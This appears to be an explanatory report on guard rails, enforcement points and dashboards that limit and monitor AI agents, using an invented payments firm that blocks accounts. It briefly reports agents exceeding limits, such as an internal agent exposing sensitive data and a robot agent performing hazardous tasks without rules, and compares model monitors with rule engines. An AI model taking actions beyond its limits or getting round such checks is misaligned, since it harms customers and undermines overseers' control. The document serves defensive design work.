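# Guard rails and monitoring dashboards for AI agents in business operations

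## What guard rails and dashboards do for a business agent

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions through software tools, over several steps. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers, refund purchases, order stock and review suspicious accounts. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can act in the firm's own systems, so it can move money or lock a customer out before any employee has looked at the case.

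Card issuers have declined payments automatically for decades, using fixed rules and statistical scores. An AI agent has more discretion. It chooses which records to look up, in what order, and how much weight to give a customer's letter against a payment history. This discretion makes agents useful for messy cases, but it also makes their mistakes hard to list in advance. Firms therefore need guard rails, which limit what an agent can do, and dashboards, which show what it has been doing.

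### One case from start to finish

A tool is a function in the firm's software that the agent can call by name. For example, one tool looks up an account's history and another places a hold on a payment. The language model only produces text, so it calls a tool by writing the tool's name and the details it needs in a fixed format. An ordinary program reads this text, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. The agent repeats this loop until it closes the case.

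In an invented example, a payments firm has a flower wholesaler as a customer, which usually receives payments of about 300. One morning 9,000 arrives from a payer the wholesaler has never dealt with. The firm's monitoring software raises an alert, opens a case and sends the agent the account number, the payment and the reason for the alert. The agent calls the look-up tool, which returns two years of regular trade and no complaints. Another call shows that the payer is a hotel that registered as a company the month before. This evidence doesn't prove fraud or rule it out, so the agent puts a hold on the payment and asks the wholesaler for the invoice. The wholesaler uploads it the next day. The agent finds that the amount and date match, lifts the hold, writes a two-sentence explanation and closes the case.

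Holding a payment, requesting an invoice and releasing the payment all affect the customer, while looking up a history does not. A hold on the wrong payment can leave a florist unable to pay for Friday's delivery. Agents increasingly use tools that take actions like these. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) puts the share of tools that directly edit files, run code or execute financial transactions at 27% in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026.

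### Why a firm needs both

A guard rail is any limit or check that decides whether an agent's action may take effect. In the florist's case, one guard rail might refuse any block without a stated reason, and another might make every hold above a certain sum wait for an employee. When the agent requests an action, the guard rail allows it, refuses it or makes it wait. Guard rails run in the enforcement point, a program between the agent and its tools.

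A dashboard is a regularly updated display of figures computed from many action records, which are stored entries of who acted, on whom, under which rule, why, and with what result. It might show how many accounts the agent blocked this week and last week, and which groups of customers those accounts belonged to. A dashboard does not stop actions itself, but a manager who reads it can change a limit, call for a review or switch the agent off. By then, the actions behind the figures have already taken effect.

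The case for using both guard rails and dashboards is that most guard rails miss patterns across requests. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, point out that the usual rule engines assess each request with no memory of earlier ones. In their example, one transfer of 4,800 dollars is normal. A rule that checks each transfer on its own will also pass five in a row to the same destination, even though together they look like structuring, the practice of splitting a large sum into small ones to stay below a reporting limit.

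They divide the risk that escapes such checks into three parts. An agent's behaviour can drift, for instance after an update to the underlying model, although nobody has changed a line of code. Decisions that each look correct can add up to unequal treatment of one group of customers. And an action can be harmless alone but not as part of a sequence, as with the transfers. Marín and Chaudhary write the sum of these as B̂(x), an estimated upper bound on the risk that nobody can observe in a single action, and propose to allow an action x only if

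S(x) ≥ B̂(x) + ε

where S(x) is an estimate, from the available evidence, of the agent's capacity to act correctly and ε is a safety margin. The practical content of the formula is that B̂(x) needs history. Drift shows only against a record of earlier behaviour, unequal treatment only in a comparison between groups. A system that keeps no history in effect sets those terms to zero, and so overstates how safe the next action is.

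Marín and Chaudhary's account is theoretical. They call the rule a design principle, not a theorem, offer the division into three parts as a conjecture, and leave quantitative testing of their software to later work. The narrower point about memory does not depend on any of that, because it follows from the information available to a check on a single request.

Guard rails and dashboards overlap somewhat, because some guard rails also count actions. A circuit breaker, for example, automatically suspends a kind of action when its number or value passes a limit. But somebody has to choose what it counts. A circuit breaker with a limit on total blocks will not trip if the total stays level while the mix of customers affected changes, and the firm can set a separate limit for that only if it already knows about the danger.

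Srikumar and Nguyen respond to the objection that firms should confine agents so tightly that there is little left to monitor. They reply that constraints assume "you can predict failures", while monitoring is for failures that nobody predicted. That seems right, but monitoring can't replace limits, because a failure can do damage before anyone notices it. In one case their article describes, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before the company caught it. Tight limits reduce what an agent can do in that time, and good monitoring might shorten it to ten minutes. Srikumar and Nguyen also warn that there are no mature tools yet for watching agents in real time at the volume firms now deploy them.

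### The running example in figures

The running example is the payments firm that serves the florist, and all its figures are invented. It has 200,000 customers. Of these, 2,000 are high-value customers who bring in 50,000 a year each, and the others bring in 500 each. The agent reviews suspicious accounts and can release an account, ask for documents, hold a payment, or block the account. It blocks about 400 customers a week, of whom 2 are normally high-value.

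| Invented figures | High-value customers | Other customers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |
| Yearly revenue per customer | 50,000 | 500 | 995 (average) |
| Yearly revenue in total | 100 million | 99 million | 199 million |
| Blocks in a normal week | 2 | 398 | 400 |
| Share of the group blocked in a week | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Yearly revenue of the customers blocked in a week | 100,000 | 199,000 | 299,000 |

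One per cent of the customers thus bring in about half of the revenue, and a block on one of them puts as much revenue at risk as blocks on a hundred others. A plain count of blocks reveals little of this. In the bottom row, high-value customers account for only two of the week's 400 blocks, or half of one per cent, but for a third of the revenue of the customers affected. In most weeks, an employee who read a random sample of 50 blocks would find no high-value customers.

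The agent places about 20,800 blocks a year, including about 104 on high-value customers. These counts don't measure how many of the blocks were correct. A week is normal if it resembles the weeks before it, so the agent may have been making the same mistakes all along. The problem in the example starts later, when the agent begins to block high-value customers by mistake.

### The error that leaves no trace

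An agent that reviews accounts can let a fraudster through, or it can block a customer who has done nothing to justify it (a wrongful block).

People tend to notice fraud that gets through, because a victim complains, a bank claims the money back, and the finance department books a loss that somebody has to explain at the end of the month. An investigator can also trace the loss to a particular case, open its record, and find the release that should not have happened.

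A firm may never learn that its agent has wrongly blocked an honest customer. Some blocked customers will appeal, which gives the firm a chance to discover the mistake. Others will open an account with a competitor, and the firm's books will show them as ordinary departures rather than as revenue lost to fraud control. The block also prevents the firm from collecting the evidence that would show it was wrong. When the agent releases a fraudster, the firm finds out because the fraudster goes on to commit fraud, but a blocked customer can no longer trade, so honest customers and fraudsters look the same in the payment data after a block. This argument rests on how the records are produced, not on a measured result, and it doesn't show how many customers firms lose in this way.

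If managers see mostly the fraud that got through, nearly every error they see is a reason to make the agent stricter. Marín and Chaudhary describe a loop that can make this worse in systems that adjust themselves. When a system has little data on a group of customers, it applies stricter thresholds to them. This leads to more blocks, which the system counts as further signs of abnormal behaviour, so the thresholds stay strict or tighten again. A firm should worry about this for a group such as 2,000 customers among 200,000 whose payments are far larger than most.

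Somebody has to choose how to weigh false alarms against missed violations, and that choice can come down to two numbers in a settings file. Marín and Chaudhary say they would rather accept some false alarms than miss real violations. Yet the part of their system that learns where to set its threshold scores a false positive at −2 and a false negative at −1, which, on the usual meaning of those terms, penalizes false alarms twice as heavily as missed violations. Whatever its value, a single ratio would suit the payments firm poorly, because one wrongful block there can cost a hundred times as much revenue as another.

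### How many firms let agents act

The most detailed recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey published on 26 October by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents and 80% used them to support decisions. Only 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Just 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

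The invented payments firm is therefore ahead of most real ones. Even counting deployments planned for the following year, no more than 9% of the 105 firms surveyed expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. Blocking an account is at least as serious for the customer as most of these. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Firms that finish a long questionnaire about AI may also be keener on it than the rest.

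Other surveys give lower figures, partly because they cover different firms and questions. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) reports that 52% of financial firms were at some stage of adopting agents, but 29% were still running pilots, which leaves 23% at a more mature stage. The figures are much lower outside finance. The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, found in June 2026 that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI of any kind, and only a tenth of those used it extensively.

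The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full UK survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA also observed in 2026 that some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, which it considered poor practice.

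Before the agent handles a live case, a firm like the one in the example decides which actions the agent may take alone, builds those limits into a program outside the model, and arranges for people or a second model to review individual actions it does not want to leave to the agent. It then has to record what the agent did and what followed, because managers' reports and any alarm for an unusual rate of blocks among high-value customers depend on those records. After an alarm, the firm has to find out which blocks were wrong, stop the agent and restore the customers it blocked. The research behind these steps is uneven, and the gaps matter most to a firm that is about to give an agent more freedom.

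## Deciding which actions the agent may take alone

A firm has to decide how much freedom an agent gets for each action, because an agent that can safely ask a customer for an invoice may do great damage by blocking the customer's account. The firm can group actions into tiers according to how much freedom the agent has. Four tiers cover most cases: actions the agent may take alone, actions it may take alone within a set limit, actions it may take only after approval, and actions it may never take.

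The most detailed official guidance on this sorting comes from Singapore. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced a framework on 22 January 2026 for firms that deploy agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the framework, which is not legally binding. Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) appeared on 20 May. It includes changes made in response to more than 60 companies and case studies from several of them. IMDA wants firms to limit the risks before an agent starts work, keep people accountable for it, build technical controls, and tell users what the agent can do.

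### Listing and rating the actions

The firm begins by listing every action the agent's tools permit. This list is often longer than its managers expect. A tool meant for correcting misspelt names in customer records, for example, might also be able to change the bank account that receives a customer's money. The firm should therefore base the list on the tools themselves, not on the agent's written instructions. Some agents can take too many actions to list. IMDA describes computer-use agents, which operate a browser and a desktop as a person would and can therefore do anything a person could do there. For these agents, a firm can only limit which systems they reach.

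The firm then rates each action by the harm an error would do, how far anyone could undo it, how many people it could affect, and how soon the error would show. IMDA's risk factors include harm and reversibility. IMDA adds that a change can be hard to reverse because it creates obligations to others, as a sale or a contract does. Its list, which it calls non-exhaustive, leaves out the delay before an error shows, but that delay determines how often the agent can repeat the error. Suppose a fault makes one in twenty of the payments firm's 400 weekly blocks wrong. The fault would affect 20 customers if it showed after one week and 260 if it showed after 13.

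One of IMDA's case studies follows a similar procedure. Dayos, a company that automates business software, introduced an agent for its internal IT requests. Before the launch, it scored each type of request by how severe an error would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to the links between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving 121,000 dollars a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so the case does not show how much harm the sorting prevented.

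MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, assigns each agent as a whole to one of five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, and those at the higher levels get a much heavier one. This is quicker than rating individual actions, but it works badly for an agent whose actions differ widely in risk, because a single level will be too loose for its most dangerous action or too strict for the rest.

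Even a single rule for each named action may be too coarse. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, lets a developer approve a type of command in advance, such as fetching documentation from a website. If a later command has the same form but also writes an unexpected file, the system can ask for approval again. Similarly, a payments firm can put "block an account" in different tiers for different customers.

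### The four actions of the payments firm

The ratings, caps and tiers in this table belong to the invented example.

| Action | Harm of an error | Can the firm undo it? | Who feels it | When an error shows | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for documents | Delay and annoyance | Mostly | The customer | Within days | Alone |
| Release an account | Fraud losses | Rarely, once the money has left | Victims of the fraud | After weeks | Alone, if the sum in question is below 10,000 |
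| Hold a payment | A late payment | Yes, but not its consequences | The customer and anyone waiting for the money | Within days | Alone, up to 10,000 and for three days |
| Block an account | Loss of all trade through the account | Partly, since the customer may have left | The customer, its staff and its suppliers | Perhaps never | Ordinary customers: alone, within a daily cap. High-value customers: after approval |

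A release avoids disturbing the customer, but a mistaken release is harder to undo than a mistaken hold. An employee can lift a hold the next day, while money that a fraudster has withdrawn is hard to recover. The cap on releases therefore matters as much as the cap on holds. In the florist's case, the agent could hold and then release the 9,000 on its own because the sum stayed under both caps.

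None of the four actions belongs in the "never" tier, but other functions on the tool list may well belong there, such as changing a customer's payout details or deleting an account's history. The firm should remove those from the agent's tools.

A cap can vary with the amount a firm expects to pay. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorizes a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. An agent that tried to pay everyone twice would exceed that ceiling.

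The firm must also decide what happens when an action needs approval and nobody is available to give it. IMDA recommends that the system refuse the action by default. This is sound for payments and deletions, but refusing to block a suspicious account leaves a possible fraudster free to trade, and refusing to unblock one leaves an honest customer locked out. A short hold on the payments in question does less harm than either, provided it expires or passes to an employee by a set time.

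### Milder measures than a block

Blocking an account stops everything the customer does with it, even when the firm suspects only one payment. A narrower restriction can often prevent the loss the firm fears. The firm can hold the single payment, as with the florist. If it suspects that someone has stolen a customer's password, it can stop payments to new recipients while regular suppliers still get their money. If it is worried about a sudden rise in turnover, it can limit how much leaves the account each day and still let money in.

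These measures also let the business keep gathering evidence, which a block would prevent. A customer with a limited account continues to trade, and after a week or two the pattern of trades may show whether a block is justified.

But a real fraudster also gains time, and may notice the limit and change methods. A block is still the right measure when the evidence is strong or when money could leave by several routes at once. In other cases, the firm can require the agent to choose the mildest measure that would stop the suspected loss and to record why a milder one would not work.

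### When approval is worth its cost

An approval gate holds an action until a person or a second model approves or rejects it. Each gate costs money and takes time, so a firm needs a rule for where to put them. For blocks, the rule is to compare the expected cost with and without a review.

Let p be the chance that a block is wrong and L the loss from a wrong block. Without a review, the expected loss from wrong blocks is p × L for each block. A reviewer who catches a share r of the wrong blocks reduces this to p × (1 − r) × L. The review itself costs c. It also delays every block, including the justified ones, and the fraud that can happen during the wait has an expected cost of d. The review therefore pays when

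p × r × L > c + d

In the invented firm, p is 2% and r is 0.7 for all customers, and a review costs 5. L is 30% of a customer's yearly revenue.

| Invented figures | Ordinary customer | High-value customer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong block (L) | 150 | 15,000 |
| Expected saving from a review (p × r × L) | 2.1 | 210 |
| Cost of the review (c) | 5 | 5 |
| Expected fraud loss while waiting (d) | 1 | 40 |
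| Total cost (c + d) | 6 | 45 |
| Does the review pay? | No | Yes |

The result for high-value customers holds up well if the estimates are wrong. Review would still be worthwhile if only one block in 200 were mistaken, or if the reviewer caught only one mistake in five. The result for ordinary customers is less certain, because review becomes worthwhile if more than 5.7% of blocks are wrong. The firm may not know whether its error rate exceeds that threshold, because many wrongly blocked customers leave without complaint. Review of ordinary customers would also become worthwhile if a second model could catch as many mistakes at 0.5 per case, since the total cost would be 1.5 against a saving of 2.1. The share of mistakes caught, r = 0.7, is an assumption for both people and models.

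The rule leaves out cases where the reviewer reverses a justified block and lets a fraudster back in. If this happens in a share f of the justified blocks and costs F each time, the right-hand side of the rule grows by (1 − p) × f × F. For high-value customers, with f at 1%, review would cost more than it saves only if F exceeded about 16,800, which is a large but possible loss for accounts of this size.

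The tiers can also reduce d. If the agent may hold the suspicious payment without approval while the block waits for a reviewer, most of the fraud that d stands for can't happen, and the reviewer has time to read the case. A short hold usually does an honest customer far less harm than a block.

### Better protection for richer customers

As it stands, the rule sends only two of the week's 400 blocks to review, both of high-value customers. At p = 2%, the agent wrongly blocks about eight ordinary customers a week, or more than 400 a year, and about two high-value customers a year. Reviewers could therefore prevent only about two wrongful blocks a year, while hundreds of others took effect without review. It is reasonable to object that this gives richer customers better protection against the same mistake.

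The objection is correct about the rule as the firm has filled it in, because L includes only the firm's loss and not the customer's. A sole trader who brings the firm 500 a year may depend on the account for rent and wages, while a large company with accounts at three banks may hardly notice a one-day block.

One response is to let signs of hardship or dependence trigger a review as well. Suppose an ordinary customer would lose 600 in wages through a wrongful block. If the firm adds this to its own loss of 150, L becomes 750 and the expected saving from a review rises to 10.5, well above the cost of 6. Signs of dependence might include regular wages paid into the account, a balance that falls to almost nothing each month, or a note that the customer is vulnerable. If a tenth of ordinary blocks show such signs, the firm would do about 40 more reviews a week, at a cost of 240. Fraudsters could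 imitate the signs, but they would gain only a review and a little time.

This reply answers much of the objection, but some customers in trouble show no sign of it in their payment data and would still get no review. The firm could review everyone. On the invented figures, reviewing all the ordinary blocks would cost about 80,000 a year more than it saved, or 0.04% of revenue. The rule selects only the reviews that earn back their cost, and a firm can afford many more. Whether to pay for them is a question of fairness, which its managers should decide openly rather than leave implicit in the value of L.

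### Widening freedom in stages

A new agent has no track record on the firm's own cases, so the estimates used to set the tiers are weak at first. A cautious firm gives the agent less freedom than the tiers would eventually allow and expands that freedom as results come in.

At first the agent only proposes actions. An employee reads each case and acts, and the firm compares the proposals with what turned out to be right. Some firms stay at this stage. OCBC, a Singapore bank, described to IMDA a system in its private banking arm that reads tax returns and other documents and drafts a memo on the source of a client's wealth. The system makes no decisions, and people must validate the memo.

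If the proposals are good enough, the payments firm might let the agent act alone on 5% of ordinary cases, then on 25%, and then on all of them within the caps. It should choose these cases at random, because results from only the easy ones would be weak evidence of how the agent handles the rest.

The firm needs to write down a test for each step beforehand, or it will give in to the pressure to save staff time. For ordinary customers, the rule for approval suggests letting the agent block without review when the firm has good evidence that fewer than 5.7% of the agent's blocks are wrong. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if a check of n blocks finds no mistakes, the true share of wrong blocks is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. About 53 checked blocks without a mistake would therefore pass the test. A check of 200 blocks that found four mistakes would also pass. The check has to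 be more thorough than the routine review, which in the example misses three wrong blocks in ten. The test should also cover fraud after releases, which takes weeks to appear, so the firm can't rush from one stage to the next.

The same arithmetic gives a very different answer for high-value customers, where reviewing blocks is worth the cost unless fewer than about 0.43% of them are wrong. To show that the error rate is that low, the firm would need about 700 checked blocks with no mistakes. At 104 such blocks a year, that would take nearly seven years. The model behind the agent would change many times before then, so the approval requirement for these blocks is in practice permanent.

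IMDA also recommends rolling out agents gradually, by expanding who can use them, which tools they may call, or which systems they can access. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, began doing this with coding agents in October 2025. It first gave them to its own employees, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a controlled way to connect to approved tools, and had testers attack these safeguards. It then began extending the agents to developers in other government agencies, with contractors to follow. The case study describes what GovTech learned in the first phase but gives no numerical criteria for starting the second.

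A firm should reduce an agent's freedom to act alone when the basis for that freedom changes. IMDA counts a model update or a change in autonomy as a material change that may call for a full governance review. The payments firm could sensibly return the agent to 5% of cases after each model update until it passes the test again.

### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these choices into legal duties, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, presented as amended to 27 July 2026, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. According to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Firms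 that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024).

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act to delay these requirements, citing delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new starting date for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, as 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

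The payments firm's agent probably falls outside the high-risk class, though not simply because of the exemption for fraud detection. Point 5(b) of Annex III of the Act lists systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score as high-risk, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the exemption applies only if fraud detection is the main intended use. DLA Piper (2026) describes this as a narrow reading. The exemption does not cover checks for money laundering or terrorist financing, which a review of suspicious accounts may well include.

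But a system needs the exemption only if it would otherwise fall under point 5(b). The Commission defines an evaluation of creditworthiness as an assessment of a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe. An agent that looks for stolen money does not make that assessment. The draft therefore leaves money-laundering checks outside point 5(b) unless the firm also intends them for judging credit. The agent would fall under point 5(b) if the firm used it to decide who gets an overdraft. Sole traders count as natural persons under this point, but a system that scores them on business data alone would not be covered.

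Requiring a person to approve the decisions does not change this result, because the Commission classifies a system by its intended purpose. Dividing the work among several agents does not change it either, because the Commission treats linked components that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system. The guidelines that set out these positions are still drafts. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, and that the guidelines are not law but authorities will start from them. A firm whose system is not high-risk may still owe a blocked customer an explanation or a remedy under other rules.

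### Bank guidance in the United States

US regulators have left agents out of their current guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a faulty quantitative model. Three federal agencies issued the guidance on 17 April 2026, replacing the earlier version. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and places them outside the guidance's scope. The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

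In a bank that works like the payments firm, the guidance applies to a statistical score that flags an unusual payment, because the score counts as a model. Oddly, the exclusion means the guidance does not apply to the agent that reads the flag and blocks the customer. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on model risk in systems used to comply with anti-money-laundering rules.

According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, generative and agentic tools remain subject to banks' general risk-management expectations. Those expectations contain no tiers or approval rules for agents, so a bank has to write its own and be ready to defend them to its examiners. In April the agencies said they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents.

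## Enforcing the limits outside the model

The payments firm's tiers and caps take effect only when the enforcement point, the program between the agent and its tools, checks each requested action against them. Writing the limits into the agent's instructions would be less work than building an enforcement point, but instructions alone can't stop the agent from exceeding the limits when the model makes a mistake.

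### Why an instruction does not enforce a limit

A model's prompt is the text it receives before it answers. An instruction in the prompt such as "never block a high-value customer without approval" makes an unapproved block less likely, and with a good model much less likely. But the model processes the instruction together with the account history and the customer's letters, and all of it only influences which words the model produces next. In a long case, the model may give the instruction too little weight, or it may mistake a high-value customer for an ordinary one. If it then requests the block, the instruction can't stop the request.

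*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an article from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argues that because a program has to run every tool for the model, a limit in that program applies no matter what the model writes. AWS sells such a program and has an interest in the argument, but the argument follows from how agents work.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that reviews commands with a program that enforces fixed rules, using recorded runs of coding agents, 344 harmful and 1,590 harmless. The model, Claude Code's Auto Mode, stopped 91.6% of the harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones with its default rules. With the researchers' own detailed rules, it stopped only 3.5% of the harmless runs but also slightly fewer harmful ones (89.2%), because it did not consistently apply the list of permitted internet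 addresses it had been given. The program, with the same detailed rules, stopped all 344 harmful runs. The comparison favours the program, since the researchers left out runs with actions it could not trace. It also tests a model that judges another agent's commands, which is a different task from obeying rules while doing the work.

Instructions are still worth writing because they help an agent do its job. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026) tested a policy layer for CUGA, IBM's open-source agent for office work. The layer can reject a request before the agent starts, add step-by-step guidance to the prompt, add advice to tool descriptions, pause a risky tool call until a person confirms it, and reformat the final answer. On 26 back-office tasks, the open model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded in 49.2% of attempts without the layer and 82.3%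 with it. On 27 insurance tasks, its success rate rose from 75% to 100%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 also improved on both sets.

These gains reflect how well the agent does its tasks more than how well its actions are controlled. In a separate trial on the back-office tasks, the average score rose from 12.0 of 26 with no policies to 18.7 with two and 20.3 with five. The appendix lists all five as guidance, including an instruction to compute an average when a user asks for a typical value and a warning about 19 unreliable tools. The pause for confirmation, which does stop actions, appears only in a demonstration, without a count of harmful actions prevented. The guidance also increased GPT-4.1's usage on the back-office tasks from 2.7 million to 8.8 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

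### One block request, step by step

In the invented payments firm, the agent decides to block account 48213, which belongs to a phone shop. It writes a request that names the action, the account and the evidence. The evidence is that a bank has reported a stolen card and the shop's identity document does not match the company register.

The enforcement point first identifies the agent from the credential on the connection, ignoring any identity given in the request text. It then looks up the shop's class and yearly revenue in the firm's customer database, the sum in question in the payment system, and the day's running totals in its own memory. If the agent supplied these facts instead, one mistake by the model would defeat the check. AWS also separates trusted data from the model's input in an example about a retailer's discounts. The customer's tier comes from a signed identity token that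 the model can't change. The order quantity comes from the model, so the rule accepts only certain quantities.

The phone shop is an ordinary customer, the day's totals are low, and the firm's records confirm both pieces of evidence, so the enforcement point allows the block, adds it to the totals and runs the tool. If the shop were a high-value customer, the request would wait at an approval gate. If the only evidence were a single alert, the enforcement point would refuse the block and return the reason, so that the agent could ask for documents instead. The enforcement point writes an action record in all three cases. Refusals need a record because the customer database will not show them.

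The safe default is for the enforcement point to refuse requests that no rule covers. AWS's product does this, and a prohibition in it overrides any permission. It also omits tools that the rules would always refuse from the list the agent receives. This suits the "never" tier, since an agent is unlikely to request a tool that isn't on its list.

A firm that buys an enforcement point should check which facts its rules can use. According to AWS, the product's ordinary rules can use only the input of the tool call and tags on the identity that makes the call. Neither includes the class of the customer the agent wants to block. The payments firm could have the block tool look up the class itself, or it could create separate tools for ordinary and high-value customers, each of which rejects accounts of the other class.

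### Identities and credentials

The check on identity works only if each agent has its own identity. If a firm runs a new agent under a shared account for convenience, because the account already has all the access the agent needs, the day's totals mix the agent's blocked actions with those of other programs. The firm also can't cut off the agent without cutting off those programs.

A credential is a digital key that proves an identity to another system. A narrow credential gives access only to the functions the agent needs, so the review agent's credential might work for look-ups and holds but not for payroll. A short-lived credential expires after, say, 15 minutes, so a copy left in a log file or a test program soon becomes useless. In the safest arrangement, the agent's credential works only at the enforcement point, and only the enforcement point holds the credential for the account system.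 A direct call from the agent to the account system then fails, even if a developer has left a connection open.

When an agent acts on behalf of a particular employee, AWS recommends passing the employee's identity along with the request, so that the system behind the tool can apply that person's access rights. An agent helping a junior clerk can then open only the files the clerk could open.

### Four rules for the payments firm

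These rules and their limits are from the invented example. The enforcement point checks the rules in order and stops at the first one that applies. After an approval, it checks the request again, starting with the first rule.

```
When the agent requests "block account":

RULE 1  More than one kind of evidence
  if the firm's records confirm fewer than 2 kinds of evidence
  then REFUSE and return the reason

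RULE 2  Approval for high-value customers
  if the customer is high-value
  and nobody has approved this block in the past 24 hours
  then HOLD for a reviewer

RULE 3  Daily cap
  if blocks today + this one > 80
  then HOLD for an employee

RULE 4  Circuit breaker
  if yearly revenue of customers blocked today
     + yearly revenue of this customer >= 150,000
  then HOLD, and SUSPEND all blocks until a manager restarts them

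Otherwise ALLOW.
```

For the first rule, the firm has to define what counts as a separate kind of evidence. The florist's 9,000 was unusual in both size and payer, but both oddities came from one payment and should count once. A report from a bank or a false document would count as a second kind. The enforcement point also has to find each item in the firm's records, because an agent that is wrong about a customer may be wrong about the evidence too.

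The cap of 80 leaves room for ordinary variation. The agent places about 57 blocks a day on average, seven days a week. If the cases were independent, chance alone would push the daily total above 80 less than once a year. But fraud comes in waves, and justified blocks are most urgent during a wave, so the 81st request goes to an employee instead of failing.

The circuit breaker measures revenue. On a normal day, the agent blocks customers who together bring in about 43,000 a year. Even 80 ordinary customers would add only 40,000, so the breaker trips exactly when a third high-value customer is about to lose access on the same day. At the normal rate of two high-value blocks a week, this would happen by chance about once a year. Each of the three blocks would already have an approval, so the breaker mainly protects against reviewers who approve too easily. However, two wrongful blocks of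 high-value customers every day would never trip it, even though they would total 14 a week, seven times the normal number. A lower limit would catch this but would also stop justified blocks more often.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money to someone outside the user's family, the system asks the user to confirm. The researchers tested such rules on agents that write code, control a household robot and drive a car. Without the rules, the robot agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in some categories, and with them it carried out none. The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks, so the result shows that rules can stop dangers somebody has already described. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for the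 coding agent from examples, those rules caught 87% of the risky cases.

### Policy languages

Firms can write these rules in a policy language, a small programming language for access decisions. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) names Rego, Cedar and CEL as the languages used in current controls for agents. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose program for such decisions, and it queries structured data. Cedar, which AWS developed, uses "permit" and "forbid" statements that a non-programmer can follow with some patience. CEL, the Common Expression Language, consists of short expressions that another program evaluates as true or false, much like a condition in a spreadsheet cell.

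Because Cedar leaves out loops and memory, a set of rules can be analysed mathematically before anyone uses them. In an AWS example, a rule grants bulk discounts except on limited editions, and someone then limits the exception to orders above 200 units. The new rule is longer and looks stricter, but it allows a discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule did not. The analysis shows that the new version permits more than the old. It can also find rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. In the payments firm, the same comparison would flag an edit that lets the agent block more freely.

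Managers do not need to write Cedar themselves. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service, generally available since 3 March, that converts plain-English rules into Cedar. The analysis then catches contradictions in the converted rules, but only someone who knows the business can tell whether a consistent rule is what the firm wanted.

### Rules with memory

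Cedar returns the same result for the same request, whatever the agent did before, so it can check an amount but not a daily total. The evidence rule needs no history, but the cap and the circuit breaker depend on earlier blocks, and the approval rule depends on an earlier decision.

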